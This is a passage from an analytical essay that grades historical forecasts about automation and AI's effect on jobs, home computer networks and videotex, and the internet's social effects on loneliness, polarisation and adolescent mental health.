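The commission was right in its main forecast, that automation would displace workers without causing a lasting shortage of jobs. Its forecast of working hours was less accurate, because it expected a slow and irregular decline, but the decline ended within a few years.

### Why the machines did not cause mass unemployment

Wiener and the Triple Revolution committee predicted what would happen to workers based on whether machines could do their work, but several intervening developments also affected the outcome.

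**Machines took over tasks rather than whole jobs.** Bank tellers are a good example. Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that there were many more cashiers and bank tellers in 1980 than the Bureau had projected, despite talk of a "cashless society". Cash machines spread through the 1980s and 1990s, and the economist James Bessen later found that they reduced the number of tellers a typical city branch needed from about 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time selling services. The total number of tellers fell only after customers began to bank online and by telephone, which removed much of the remaining work.

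**Cheaper products raised demand.** Suppose a factory with 100 workers doubles its output per worker and cuts its prices. If sales then triple, it needs 150 workers, but if they rise by only half, it needs 75. American farms were like the second case. Between 1947 and 1964, farm productivity rose by 5.7% a year, but farm output rose by only 1.4% a year because people can eat only so much. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million over the same period.

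When goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things. A family that pays less for food has more money for health care, restaurants or schooling. Private output per hour rose by 81% between 1947 and 1965, but total employment still rose by 22%. Much of the job growth was in services and in state and local government.

**New kinds of work appeared.** David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the census did not list in 1940. Such jobs are the hardest to forecast. It is easy to see that a machine can weld, but hardly anyone in 1950 could have named the job of web designer.

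**Adoption took a long time.** Research for the commission suggested that a major discovery typically took about 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps another five to have much economic effect. By the mid-1960s, the United States had only about 16,000 computers. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) finds similar delays since the Industrial Revolution. Factory owners, for example, could not get the full benefit of electricity until they had reorganised the whole shop floor. The delay gave workers time to retire, retrain or avoid a declining trade.

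None of these steps guarantees that displaced workers will do well. The period Keynes called "temporary" can also last a very long time. British real wages did not rise much until around the middle of the nineteenth century, a lifetime after the Industrial Revolution began.

### What the optimists missed

The commission did discuss workers stranded in isolated areas with no other employers, and gave coal miners as a prime example. In a separate introduction to the report, its chairman, Howard Bowen, noted that coal-mining jobs had fallen by 46% in seven years and called Appalachia evidence of the nation's "failure to cope". But the commission treated mining and farming as the main trouble spots and expected factory employment to grow by 14% between 1964 and 1975, more than double the actual increase. In the decade after 2000, factory jobs fell from about 17 million to under 12 million, and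 many factory towns did not recover.

Machines were only one cause of the job losses, and some economists attribute most of the losses after 2000 to imports and outsourcing. To isolate the effect of robots, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American areas whose industries were well suited to robots with areas whose industries were less so. They estimated in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4%. The effect was small nationally but large in a few regions.

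The second miss concerned middle-wage jobs. Since the 1970s, employment and wage gains have gone disproportionately to the top and bottom of the labour market, a pattern Autor calls "polarization". Clerks and machine operators, whose work follows rules a programmer can write down, have lost ground. Even the official projections were slow to show the change. In 1981 the Bureau expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to provide 28% of employment growth between 1978 and 1990, but they provided 52%. Operatives, labourers and service workers provided 9% instead of the expected 34%.

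Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, nevertheless judged that the Bureau had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately since 1960. A forecast can get totals right and still miss who gains and who loses. Reviews of the 1970 and 1975 labour-force projections found that they overestimated the number of men and underestimated the number of women. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, reports that the Bureau's next four projections were all too low, mostly because it again underestimated how many women would work.

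Men's labour force participation, by contrast, fell from 77% in 1981 to about 68% in 2024, according to the official table *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 16 years and over*. Ageing accounts for part of the decline, but participation among men aged 25 to 54 also fell, from about 97% in the mid-1960s to 89%. The Triple Revolution committee was right about this group, but its explanation is harder to confirm, because lost factory jobs are only one suggested cause, along with poor health, prison records and disability benefits.

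As factory jobs disappeared, disability insurance became one of the country's main forms of support for people who had lost them. Congress had not created it to deal with automation, and Vickers and Ziebarth doubt that any of the original legislators imagined it would be used this way.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They started with official descriptions of 702 occupations. At a workshop, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of these occupations as either fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine features they expected to make a job hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave every occupation a probability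 of automation, and they counted those above 70% as high risk.

The headline number therefore depends on experts' opinions about 70 occupations. It also describes what would be technically possible "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, although newspapers often reported the figure as if they had.

An early objection to Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's forecast of job automation was that it judged whole occupations. Two bookkeepers can have quite different jobs, and many people in occupations rated as automatable spend part of the day dealing with customers or solving unusual problems. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used survey data on the tasks that individual workers perform, and in 2016 they estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

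The first decade is now over, and the listed occupations have had mixed fortunes. The model gave telemarketers a 99% probability, and their number has fallen by more than half. It gave accountants 94% and heavy-truck drivers 79%, but both occupations grew, truck drivers from about 1.6 million in 2013 to 2 million in 2023. Michael Handel checked a range of supposedly threatened occupations for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022 and found little sign that job losses had accelerated. (Andrew Yang, then a presidential candidate, predicted in 2018 that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years. That forecast was wrong.)

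The 47% figure would be wrong as a forecast of job losses within ten years. If it is read as a claim about technical possibility, it can't be judged yet, because it runs until about 2033. The model's ranking of occupations has held up badly. It gave writers and software developers only around a 4% chance of automation because their work requires originality, but text and code are now among the things AI systems produce most easily. Cooks, whose chance it put at 96%, still have to do physical work by hand.

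### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The five-year period ended in November 2021 and the ten-year period in November 2026. Late in the second period, hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year, that vacancies were at a record level, and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Regulators had by then approved hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, so a lack of products does not explain the continued demand for radiologists.

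Part of the explanation, as with bank tellers, is that interpreting images takes up only a minority of radiologists' time. They spend the rest talking to doctors and patients, choosing scans and supervising procedures. Many of the tools detect only one condition in one kind of image, and some perform worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Rules on liability and insurance payments also favour a human reader. Faster reading has probably encouraged doctors to order more scans.

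Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is much better supported, since AI does match specialists on some kinds of scan. But his advice was about training, which takes many years in medicine, and a hospital that followed it in 2016 would have been short of doctors by 2025.

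### Generative AI and young workers

Forecasts about work multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many are estimates of "exposure", the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or perform. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect 40% of jobs worldwide. Exposure can lead to higher pay or to dismissal, so employment data cannot show whether these estimates were right.

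Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was more specific in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was still below 5% at the start of 2026. The five years run until 2030, and even then the statement will be hard to refute because he said only that this could happen.

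The clearest evidence so far of an effect of AI on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. It uses data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks rather than to help them learn or check their work.

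The timing also fits other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which controls for any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. It would not control for a decision to stop hiring junior programmers in particular because borrowing had become more expensive.

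Studies of the wider labour market find much smaller effects. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

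These results are compatible. Workers in their early twenties in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, so a sharp fall in their employment would hardly change a national average. The Danish study followed people who already had jobs, so it would miss graduates who were never hired. At Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported in 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, but they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. All of these studies cover earlier and weaker AI systems than employers can now buy.

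The table gives the verdicts so far.

| Forecast | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards four to eight times higher by 2030 (Keynes) | Partly right | Average on course, typical family behind |
| A fifteen-hour week by 2030 (Keynes) | Partly right | About a quarter of the expected fall |
| Unemployment worse than in the 1930s (Wiener) | Wrong (false alarm) | Size |
| No significant private job growth (Triple Revolution) | Wrong | Direction |
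| More people leaving the labour force (Triple Revolution) | Partly right | True of men only |
| Displacement without a lasting job shortage (1966 Commission) | Right | Direction and cause |
| 47% of jobs automatable in a decade or two (Frey and Osborne) | Undecidable | Period runs to about 2033 |
| AI better than radiologists in five to ten years (Hinton) | Wrong | Timing; true of some scans only |
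| A million truck drivers out of work (Yang) | Wrong | Direction |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone (Amodei) | Undecidable | Period runs to 2030 |

### Systems that can do most tasks

The failed forecasts are good evidence that machines replace workers more slowly than forecasters expect. Capable people repeatedly saw a machine do part of a job and expected employers to replace the worker within a few years. Anyone who forecasts mass unemployment by a given date should allow for slow adoption, unexpected obstacles and the parts of a job that a demonstration leaves out.

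These past cases are much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly everything. Most of what protected employment in the past depended on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at something. Extra demand for scans creates work for radiologists only if the scans still need radiologists, and new occupations help workers only if software cannot do that work too. Horses are the usual example of workers with no other tasks to move to. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, although demand for transport had grown enormously.

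One reply to this argument is that people have believed it before. "The Triple Revolution" quoted the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, as saying that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma, and the economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. But they were wrong about the machines of their time, so their forecasts never tested what happens when machines with those abilities exist.

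The other reply is that people could still find work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and its owners would use it where it earned the most. Economists call this comparative advantage. It implies that some work would remain, but that work might not pay enough to live on. Wiener's comparison with slave labour was about this problem of low pay, which would weaken people's economic influence as well as reduce their incomes, a risk discussed in a later section. Wages and workers' share of national income would test his argument better than the unemployment rate, since people who accept very low pay count as employed.

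## Home computer networks, forecasts from 1968 to 1995

H. G. Wells expected the telephone to make commuting unnecessary, and in 1968 two American computer researchers, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, made a similar forecast about linked computers. They wrote in "The Computer as a Communication Device" that people would seldom travel purely on business, because connecting their machines would be so much more efficient. No network of the kind they described existed yet. The Arpanet, the US Defense Department network from which the internet developed, linked its first computers the following year.

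### What the network's builders expected

Licklider and Taylor thought life would be happier online because people would choose their companions by shared interests rather than "accidents of proximity". They also asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right. If only a favoured group had access, they warned, the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. Clark, Field and Richards (2010), in *Computer networks and the Internet*, quote both passages in a history of how people imagined the network's future. (David Clark helped to design the internet himself.)

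Online communities did form around shared interests. By the late 1980s Americans were running at least 5,000 bulletin boards, according to *When Media Are New*, a history by John Carey and Martin Elton. Most were single home computers that strangers dialled to read and post messages, usually about one subject. The gap in access between richer and poorer households also appeared, though it later narrowed a great deal. In August 2000 more than three-quarters of American households with incomes of at least $75,000 had internet access, compared with about one in eight of those with incomes below $15,000.

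Licklider and Taylor also forecast that unemployment would "disappear from the face of the earth forever", because adapting the network's software to each new generation of computers would keep everybody busy debugging. Clark and colleagues suspect that this was a joke. If it was serious, it was wrong. Their forecast about business trips was also wrong, as these remained common for decades. Their forecast about letters was more accurate, as the volume of American first-class mail has fallen by more than half since 2001.

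Other insiders misjudged what people would do with the network. Lawrence Roberts, who planned the Arpanet, listed five uses for it in 1967 and wrote that sending messages was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Users took to email as soon as they had it. Telephone companies had made a similar mistake by treating chatting as a waste of the line. AT&T told the engineer Paul Baran that his design for such a network would not work and that the company would not compete with itself.

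The builders also wrote very little about possible harms. Licklider and Taylor mentioned security and privacy, but Clark and colleagues found hardly any warnings in the two decades that followed. In 1988, a committee reviewing plans for a national research network worried only that it might be hard to use. In November of that year, Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disabled computers across the internet, and newspapers suddenly took an interest. Groups that campaign on internet privacy and free speech date from the 1990s. Clark and colleagues think the early writers said little about harms largely because they wanted money for a scientific network, so they described what it would do for science.

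Their evidence from Elon University's collection of old internet predictions is weak. They suggest that the internet was invisible until about 1990 because the collection has nothing from before then, but the compilers had chosen to collect predictions from 1990 to 1995. A search of 27 newspapers in *When Media Are New* is more informative. Between 1980 and 1992, the newspapers published 493 articles mentioning the internet or its forerunners, and 1,066 mentioning a rival called videotex. People were discussing the social effects of home networks in those years, including harms, but they were thinking of videotex rather than the internet.

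### Videotex and its failure in the United States

Videotex let people call up pages of text and simple graphics from a central computer, usually over a telephone line and often on a television set. Customers of Prestel, the British service that came first, dialled the computer and used numbered menus to find a page, which held up to 24 lines of 40 characters each. Teletext looked similar but was one-way. Broadcasters sent its pages in a spare part of the television signal, and the set displayed the one the viewer chose.

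Prestel's director hoped for a million sets by 1984. *The Viability of Viewdata as a Mass Medium* (Davenport, 2023) puts the number sold by then at about 24,000, of which 20,000 went to businesses.

American companies had little more success in homes. In 1983 AT&T and the newspaper publisher Knight Ridder opened a service called Viewtron to the public in southern Florida. Its terminal cost $900 at first and $600 soon afterwards, and it could only connect to Viewtron. While one person used it, nobody else in the house could make a call on the same line or watch that television. The service also offered a great deal of news and information, but customers most wanted to exchange messages. The two companies had spent more than $50 million when they closed it in 1986. Slow connections and the lack of a common technical standard held back the whole industry.

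Forecasters in the early 1980s expected between 4 million and 25 million American homes to have videotex by 1990. The actual number was about one million, according to *The Market for New Residential Services* (Carey, 1991). In France the government gave away terminals, and 5 million homes had one by early 1990. This suggests that the price of the terminal was a large part of why so few American homes had videotex, though the French used their terminals for less than three minutes a day on average.

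At least one critic identified the trouble with videotex early. In June 1982 Lauren Weinstein wrote from the University of California, Los Angeles, to the HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), a mailing list on the Arpanet. He argued that customers would have to pay for videotex themselves because advertisers wanted better displays than it could offer. He added that most trials proved little because participating households got the service free. If information became necessary for success and many people couldn't afford it, he wrote, the country would have a new social division.

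### The American home of 1998

Weinstein was criticising a $226,000 study that the National Science Foundation had commissioned from the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. In *Teletext and videotex in the United States*, Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues (1982) described family life in 1998 and discussed largely unintended social side effects, which they called "transformative effects". They pointed out that the car had changed even the design of hospital emergency rooms.

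*Technology Could Transform Society* (Reinhold, 1982), in the New York Times, reported a forecast that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Hardly anyone had a videotex terminal in 2000, but about 42% of households had internet access. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982), in Education Week, gave a similar figure for one-way teletext by the early 1990s, but American teletext had failed long before then.

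The choice of which predictions to score affects how accurate the study looks. More than 30 years later, Pew Research Center listed seven of the study's forecasts that had become familiar and three that had missed or were not yet common. By then, the successes were easy to recognise in the 314-page book. The two newspaper reporters chose their examples in June 1982, before anyone could know the outcome, and their selection contains more failures. The verdicts below draw on both lists and count statements using "might" and "could" as forecasts, because those words appear often in the study.

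### Work, news and privacy

Tydeman and colleagues expected people to do much more work at home by 1998, especially programmers, analysts and others who produce information. They correctly identified the jobs, but the change came later than they expected. In 1989 only about 3% of American workers worked at home full-time, and Carey notes that most of them had manual jobs such as knitting. In the 2000 census, 3.3% worked mainly at home. The share was below 6% in 2019, jumped to about 18% in 2021 and was about 14% in 2023.

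The forecast was therefore partly right. Home networks made remote work possible, but they had been common for well over a decade before the pandemic forced employers to try it. A survey that Carey cites was a better guide to how people would want to work. Fewer than 10% of workers wanted to work at home all the time, while between 24% and 46% liked the idea of splitting their time between home and the office, which is now the usual arrangement in jobs that people can do remotely.

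The authors also thought that a household would be able to receive news only on the subjects it cared about, and that publishers would no longer need to cover a variety of topics or be objective. Personal news pages existed by the late 1990s, and social media companies now select stories for each user. The study described readers making the selection, whereas software that tracks their habits now does much of it. But the claim was that tailored news would be possible, and it was right. (Whether such news divides people politically is a question for the next section.)

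The study's best forecast was about privacy. It said the new systems would carry "a stream of information out of the home" about what the occupants liked and did. Websites, advertisers and phone companies now routinely collect such information. In 2018 Facebook said a political consultancy might have improperly obtained data on as many as 87 million of its users. The study also warned that someone could use these systems to manipulate people for political or economic gain. Companies and campaigns have tried, but it is much harder to establish how much they have changed anyone's vote.

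### Friends, banks and ballots

Like Licklider and Taylor, Tydeman and colleagues expected electronic networks to bring together people with the same interests and skills. They added that ties with traditional peer groups might break down. Claude Fischer found that telephone users mostly called people they already knew, but strangers have met much more often through the internet. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated that about 39% of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 had met online. The evidence on older ties is mixed, so the forecast counts as partly right.

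The forecast that home banking would make branches much less important and help create national "super banks" was partly right, but too early. Banks in the 1980s charged $10 to $15 a month for the service, although it saved them money and the wealthy customers most likely to want it paid nothing for ordinary banking. About 90% of the people online were men, while in most homes women paid the bills. Home banking grew quickly only after Citibank and its rivals dropped their fees in the mid-1990s. The number of American branches kept rising until about 2009 and has since fallen by roughly a fifth. Very large national banks did appear, partly because Congress removed barriers to interstate branches in 1994.

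The study described a future in which voters would cast ballots from home and decide routine questions in regular electronic referendums. Most Americans still cannot vote online, and no state governs itself by regular electronic referendum. Estonia has allowed online voting since 2005, and about half its voters used it in the 2023 parliamentary election. The technology was therefore available, but American election officials had good reason to worry about hacking and ballot secrecy.

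Tydeman and colleagues suggested that videotex might end the two-party system, with networks of voters backing "maybe hundreds" of slates. In the 2024 US presidential election, the two main parties took about 98% of the vote. Voters can organise online as easily as Tydeman's group expected, but most American elections still have a single winner, so supporters of a small party risk wasting their votes.

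Several of the forecasts that reporters noticed in 1982 were also inaccurate. One was that families would take over much of their children's schooling, but fewer than 2% of American pupils were learning at home in 1999 and about 3% in 2019. Another was that shoppers would control factories directly by ordering goods made to their needs. Online shopping became enormous, but most of what people buy is still standard stock from a warehouse.

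### Reasoning from a function

The study was wrong about which machine would succeed but still foresaw several of its social effects, the reverse of what Wise found in the older forecasts he examined. The most likely explanation is that its forecasts were based on what the machine would do. The study used "videotex" broadly, for "the class of systems that provide electronic information to the home", according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982). That definition included CompuServe and The Source, which sent plain text to home computers. Two years later, the newsletter reported that a speaker had excluded both because they lacked good graphics. The kind of videotex the speaker meant died out, but the broader class of systems covered by the study eventually became the internet.

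The privacy forecast follows from this function. A household that asks for pages one at a time has to send each request to a distant computer, and the computer's owner can keep the requests. A long enough record reveals what the household likes, whether the requests come from a television set in 1982 or a phone today. The forecast about news follows similarly, because once each home can receive different pages, a publisher no longer has to send everyone the same ones.

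The less accurate forecasts depended on changes in policy as well as on cheap two-way information. Employers had to let people work from home, and legislators would have had to change how Americans vote.

Paul Baran, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, had reasoned similarly. In a talk in about 1966, he described people shopping in a virtual department store on their television sets. A customer would choose hardware, then tools, then call up an independent rating of two drills. He was right that people would shop from home this way, but wrong that they would do it on television sets. *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) describes his 1970 survey of the likely demand for thirty home services. A year after the survey, he brought the institute a project that produced a handbook of such forecasts, according to the institute's *Forecasting the Internet*.

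There are three reasons not to make too much of this. A definition as broad as "electronic information to the home" would have fitted almost any successor to videotex, so the forecast was less likely to be wrong. Some of the effects were already visible on a small scale, because CompuServe and The Source offered email and discussion groups. Wells also reasoned from function, and his forecast about the telephone and the office was wrong.

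### More than 4,200 predictions from the early 1990s

Forecasts multiplied once the public discovered the internet. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates compiled it in 2003. They took some of its categories from Book and Frontani (2002) in *Forecasting the Internet*, which built on Pool's earlier work.

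The compilers did not score the predictions, because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them. They did describe which way opinion leaned. According to Elon University, most of the commentary supported the following expectations:

- People would have larger social networks and take part more in civic life.
- Attackers would strike the network.
- Users would copy digital products freely.
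- Governments and businesses would use networked devices to watch people.

Warnings were much more common than they had been among the network's builders. Some writers feared that life online would reduce human contact. *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005) describes predictors who thought that privacy, free speech and even free will were under threat. Justin Hall, an early online diarist, wrote in 1995 that people would receive more personalised mail from products than from other people, which came true for email. Kevin Kelly, the editor of Wired, predicted in 1994 that every attempt to restrict copying would fail and that copyright law as people knew it would be dead in 50 years. Copying did become easy, but paid streaming now provides most of the recorded music industry's income. The prediction about copyright law is not due until 2044.

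Scoring every entry in the database would not show how accurate forecasters of the period were. The compilers began with a list of 200 "Internet personalities", identified years after the period, and added other people's predictions as they came across them. Someone who had made foolish predictions and been forgotten was less likely to be on that list. Elon University acknowledges that the database over-represents people who wrote books about the future, such as Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte. A researcher who scored 400 randomly chosen entries could estimate the share of correct predictions to within about five percentage points, but only for the database.

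A fair sample would have to be drawn from publications rather than from famous forecasters. Researchers could take every article about computer networks from a fixed set of newspapers, magazines and trade journals in randomly chosen weeks, and extract every prediction. They would count a prediction once, however often its author repeated it. At least two judges would score each prediction without knowing who had made it. To calculate a hit rate, researchers would also need a separate list of the internet's important effects.

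The verdicts below are for the United States, apart from the one on unemployment.

| Forecast | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Online communities based on shared interests (Licklider and Taylor) | Right | Direction; no size or date stated |
| Unequal access would widen the gap in opportunity (Licklider and Taylor) | Partly right | The gap in access later narrowed |
| Purely business trips would become rare (Licklider and Taylor) | Wrong | Size |
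| Unemployment would disappear (Licklider and Taylor) | Wrong | Size |
| Much more work at home by 1998 (1982 study) | Partly right | Timing; a pandemic caused the jump |
| News tailored to each household (1982 study) | Right | Direction and cause |
| Loss of privacy at home (1982 study) | Right | Direction and cause |
| Ties based on interests would replace older ones (1982 study) | Partly right | Mixed evidence on older ties |
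| Bank branches would matter much less (1982 study) | Partly right | Timing |
| Voting from home and regular electronic referendums (1982 study) | Wrong | Size |
| The end of the two-party system (1982 study) | Wrong | Size |
| Much schooling would move into the home (1982 study) | Wrong | Size |
| Shoppers would have goods made to order (1982 study) | Wrong | Size |
| Copyright law dead by 2044 (Kelly) | Undecidable | Period still running |

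## The internet, isolation, political division and AI-made election fakes

Nobody has scored the thousands of internet predictions from the early 1990s, but several hundred of the people who made them later took part in surveys about life in 2020. Elon University and the Pew Research Center ran these surveys of technology experts four times between 2005 and 2011. In *Predicting the Internet*, published at the end of 2020, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) compared eight of the majority views with what had happened and interviewed some of the participants.

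### What the experts expected of 2020

The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with four of the statements.

| Statement about 2020 | Survey | Experts | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% | 76% |
| Online cooperation has made institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 71% | 72% |
| The internet has been mostly good for my relationships | 2009–10 | 85% | 85% |
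| Social tolerance has advanced significantly, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 32% | 33% |

None of the groups was a random sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the percentages. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Future of the Internet*, report that 371 of the 895 people in the 2009–10 survey were longtime participants. The other 524 came through those experts or through links with Pew. Half of the respondents had been online since 1992 or earlier. The percentages therefore describe volunteers who mostly liked the internet.

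The statement about intelligence predicted that people would be smarter and make better choices, and that the writer Nicholas Carr would be proved wrong for suggesting in 2008 that Google was making people stupid. Vogels and colleagues call intelligence a "nebulous" concept. They cite a 2019 research review that found signs both that internet use harms attention and that it lets people go beyond what they have learned. Carr told them that later experiments supported him, including one in which the presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. Other researchers have had trouble repeating that result. The forecast can't be judged right or wrong without an agreed measure of intelligence.

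The evidence on the forecast that institutions would become more responsive is mixed. By 2019 governments had become more responsive in most countries, according to Vogels and colleagues, but most Americans doubted that their elected officials were. Many of the respondents who chose this forecast didn't fully believe it. *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports that many expected the largest changes after 2020, and that respondents generally thought businesses would change much faster than governments.

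The statement about tolerance is easier to check because it included specific measures: less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*, 56% of the 578 experts disagreed with it, and they were right. American police reported 7,783 hate crimes to the FBI in 2008 and more than 8,000 in 2020, though reporting is voluntary, so small changes in the count mean little. Murders also rose sharply in 2020. Some kinds of tolerance did grow. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% to 67% over the same years. But the statement required a broad improvement caused largely by the internet, so it was fairly safe to reject.

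The experts' reasons are more impressive than their votes. Philip Lu, a research manager at Wells Fargo, wrote that otherwise isolated people with extreme views would find one another online. Christine Boese, an information architect, expected "greater polarization of extremes, and less of the middle", but she told the reviewers in 2020 that she had not foreseen people living in separate realities offline as well.

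### What they missed about emotion

Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future argued against Carr in 2009. In 2020, he said that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, and that most other forecasters had too. He said they had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind, and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. The internet "certainly seems to be making us angry", he said, whether or not Google was making people stupid.

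Cascio was a little hard on himself, since he had written in the survey on tolerance that seeing more of one's enemies often increases hostility, especially if somebody manipulates what people see. Larry Press, a professor in California, wrote in the 2009–10 survey that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. Another respondent, quoted in *The future of social relations* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010), expected new syndromes that would be "variations of depression caused by the lack of meaningful quality relationships".

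A few people in the sample predicted the emotional effects, so these were not unforeseen in the strict sense used here. But Pew and Elon did not ask the sample to vote on any statement about anger or sadness, so the predictions appear only in comments, alongside majorities of 81% and 85% on other statements. Anyone reading only the percentages would conclude that nobody had considered these effects.

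### The "Internet Paradox" in Pittsburgh

Some writers had worried since the early 1990s that life online would reduce human contact. In 1995 Robert Kraut, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues started to test this by giving computers and internet connections to families in Pittsburgh.

Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. Software recorded how much each person used the internet, and questionnaires before and after measured their social lives and well-being. People who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became more depressed and lonelier. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does them good.

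The New York Times reported the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", but the changes were small. For example, the average number of people in a participant's local circle fell from 24 to 23. The study also compared heavy internet users with light users, who may have differed in other ways, and had no comparison group of families without the internet.

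In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2002) followed 208 of the original participants for up to three years and found that the harm had mostly faded. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), an earlier version of the research, reports that heavier use was associated with more depression in the first 12 to 18 months but less after that. The link with loneliness disappeared, and only the link with stress remained.

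They also recruited 406people who had just bought a computer or a television. To run a proper experiment, they gave free internet access to a randomly chosen half of the households that had bought computers and $225 to the other half. But within six months 84% of the households given money had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those offered free access, so the two groups were too similar to compare. The researchers had to go back to comparing heavy and light users. This time heavier users gained friends near and far, and saw more of their friends and family in person. They also knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there.

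The benefits went mainly to outgoing people, while introverts who used the internet a lot became lonelier. "When introverts are using the Internet, it seems to hurt their social well-being," Kraut said (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001).

Kiesler and colleagues think the internet itself had changed. Between 1995 and 1998 the number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled, so people who went online in 1998 were much more likely to find friends and relatives there. Evidence from one city suggests that the fear that the home internet of the 1990s would make its users lonely was a false alarm. But if the internet changed enough in three years to reverse a finding, the reassuring 2002 result could also go out of date.

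### Social media and adolescent mental health

In 2011, 28% of American high-school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless in the past year. By 2021 the figure was 42%, and among girls it was 57%. The overall figure fell to 40% in 2023. Smartphones and social media spread among teenagers in the same years. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that they were a major cause of the increase. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that the research didn't support him, and that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more.

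Surveys of individual teenagers show a weak link between digital technology use and well-being. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Such a correlation cannot show whether the technology use or the unhappiness came first.

The best evidence on cause comes from a natural experiment much like the one with American television stations. Facebook opened to students at one college after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared health surveys from students at colleges that already had Facebook with those from students at colleges that didn't yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. However,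 the study covered only college students using an early version of Facebook on computers.

Experiments in which people stop using social media also suggest that using it does slight harm. In a study of about 35,000 adults, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Those who gave up Facebook reported moods 0.06 standard deviations better, and those who gave up Instagram reported moods 0.04 better.

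Such experiments could miss much of the harm if it affects whole groups of friends. A girl who deletes Instagram while her classmates keep it may feel left out, and her classmates are still looking at their phones when she sees them. Many college students in a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn were apparently using TikTok because others did. Students wanted an average of $59 to give it up for a month on their own, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up.

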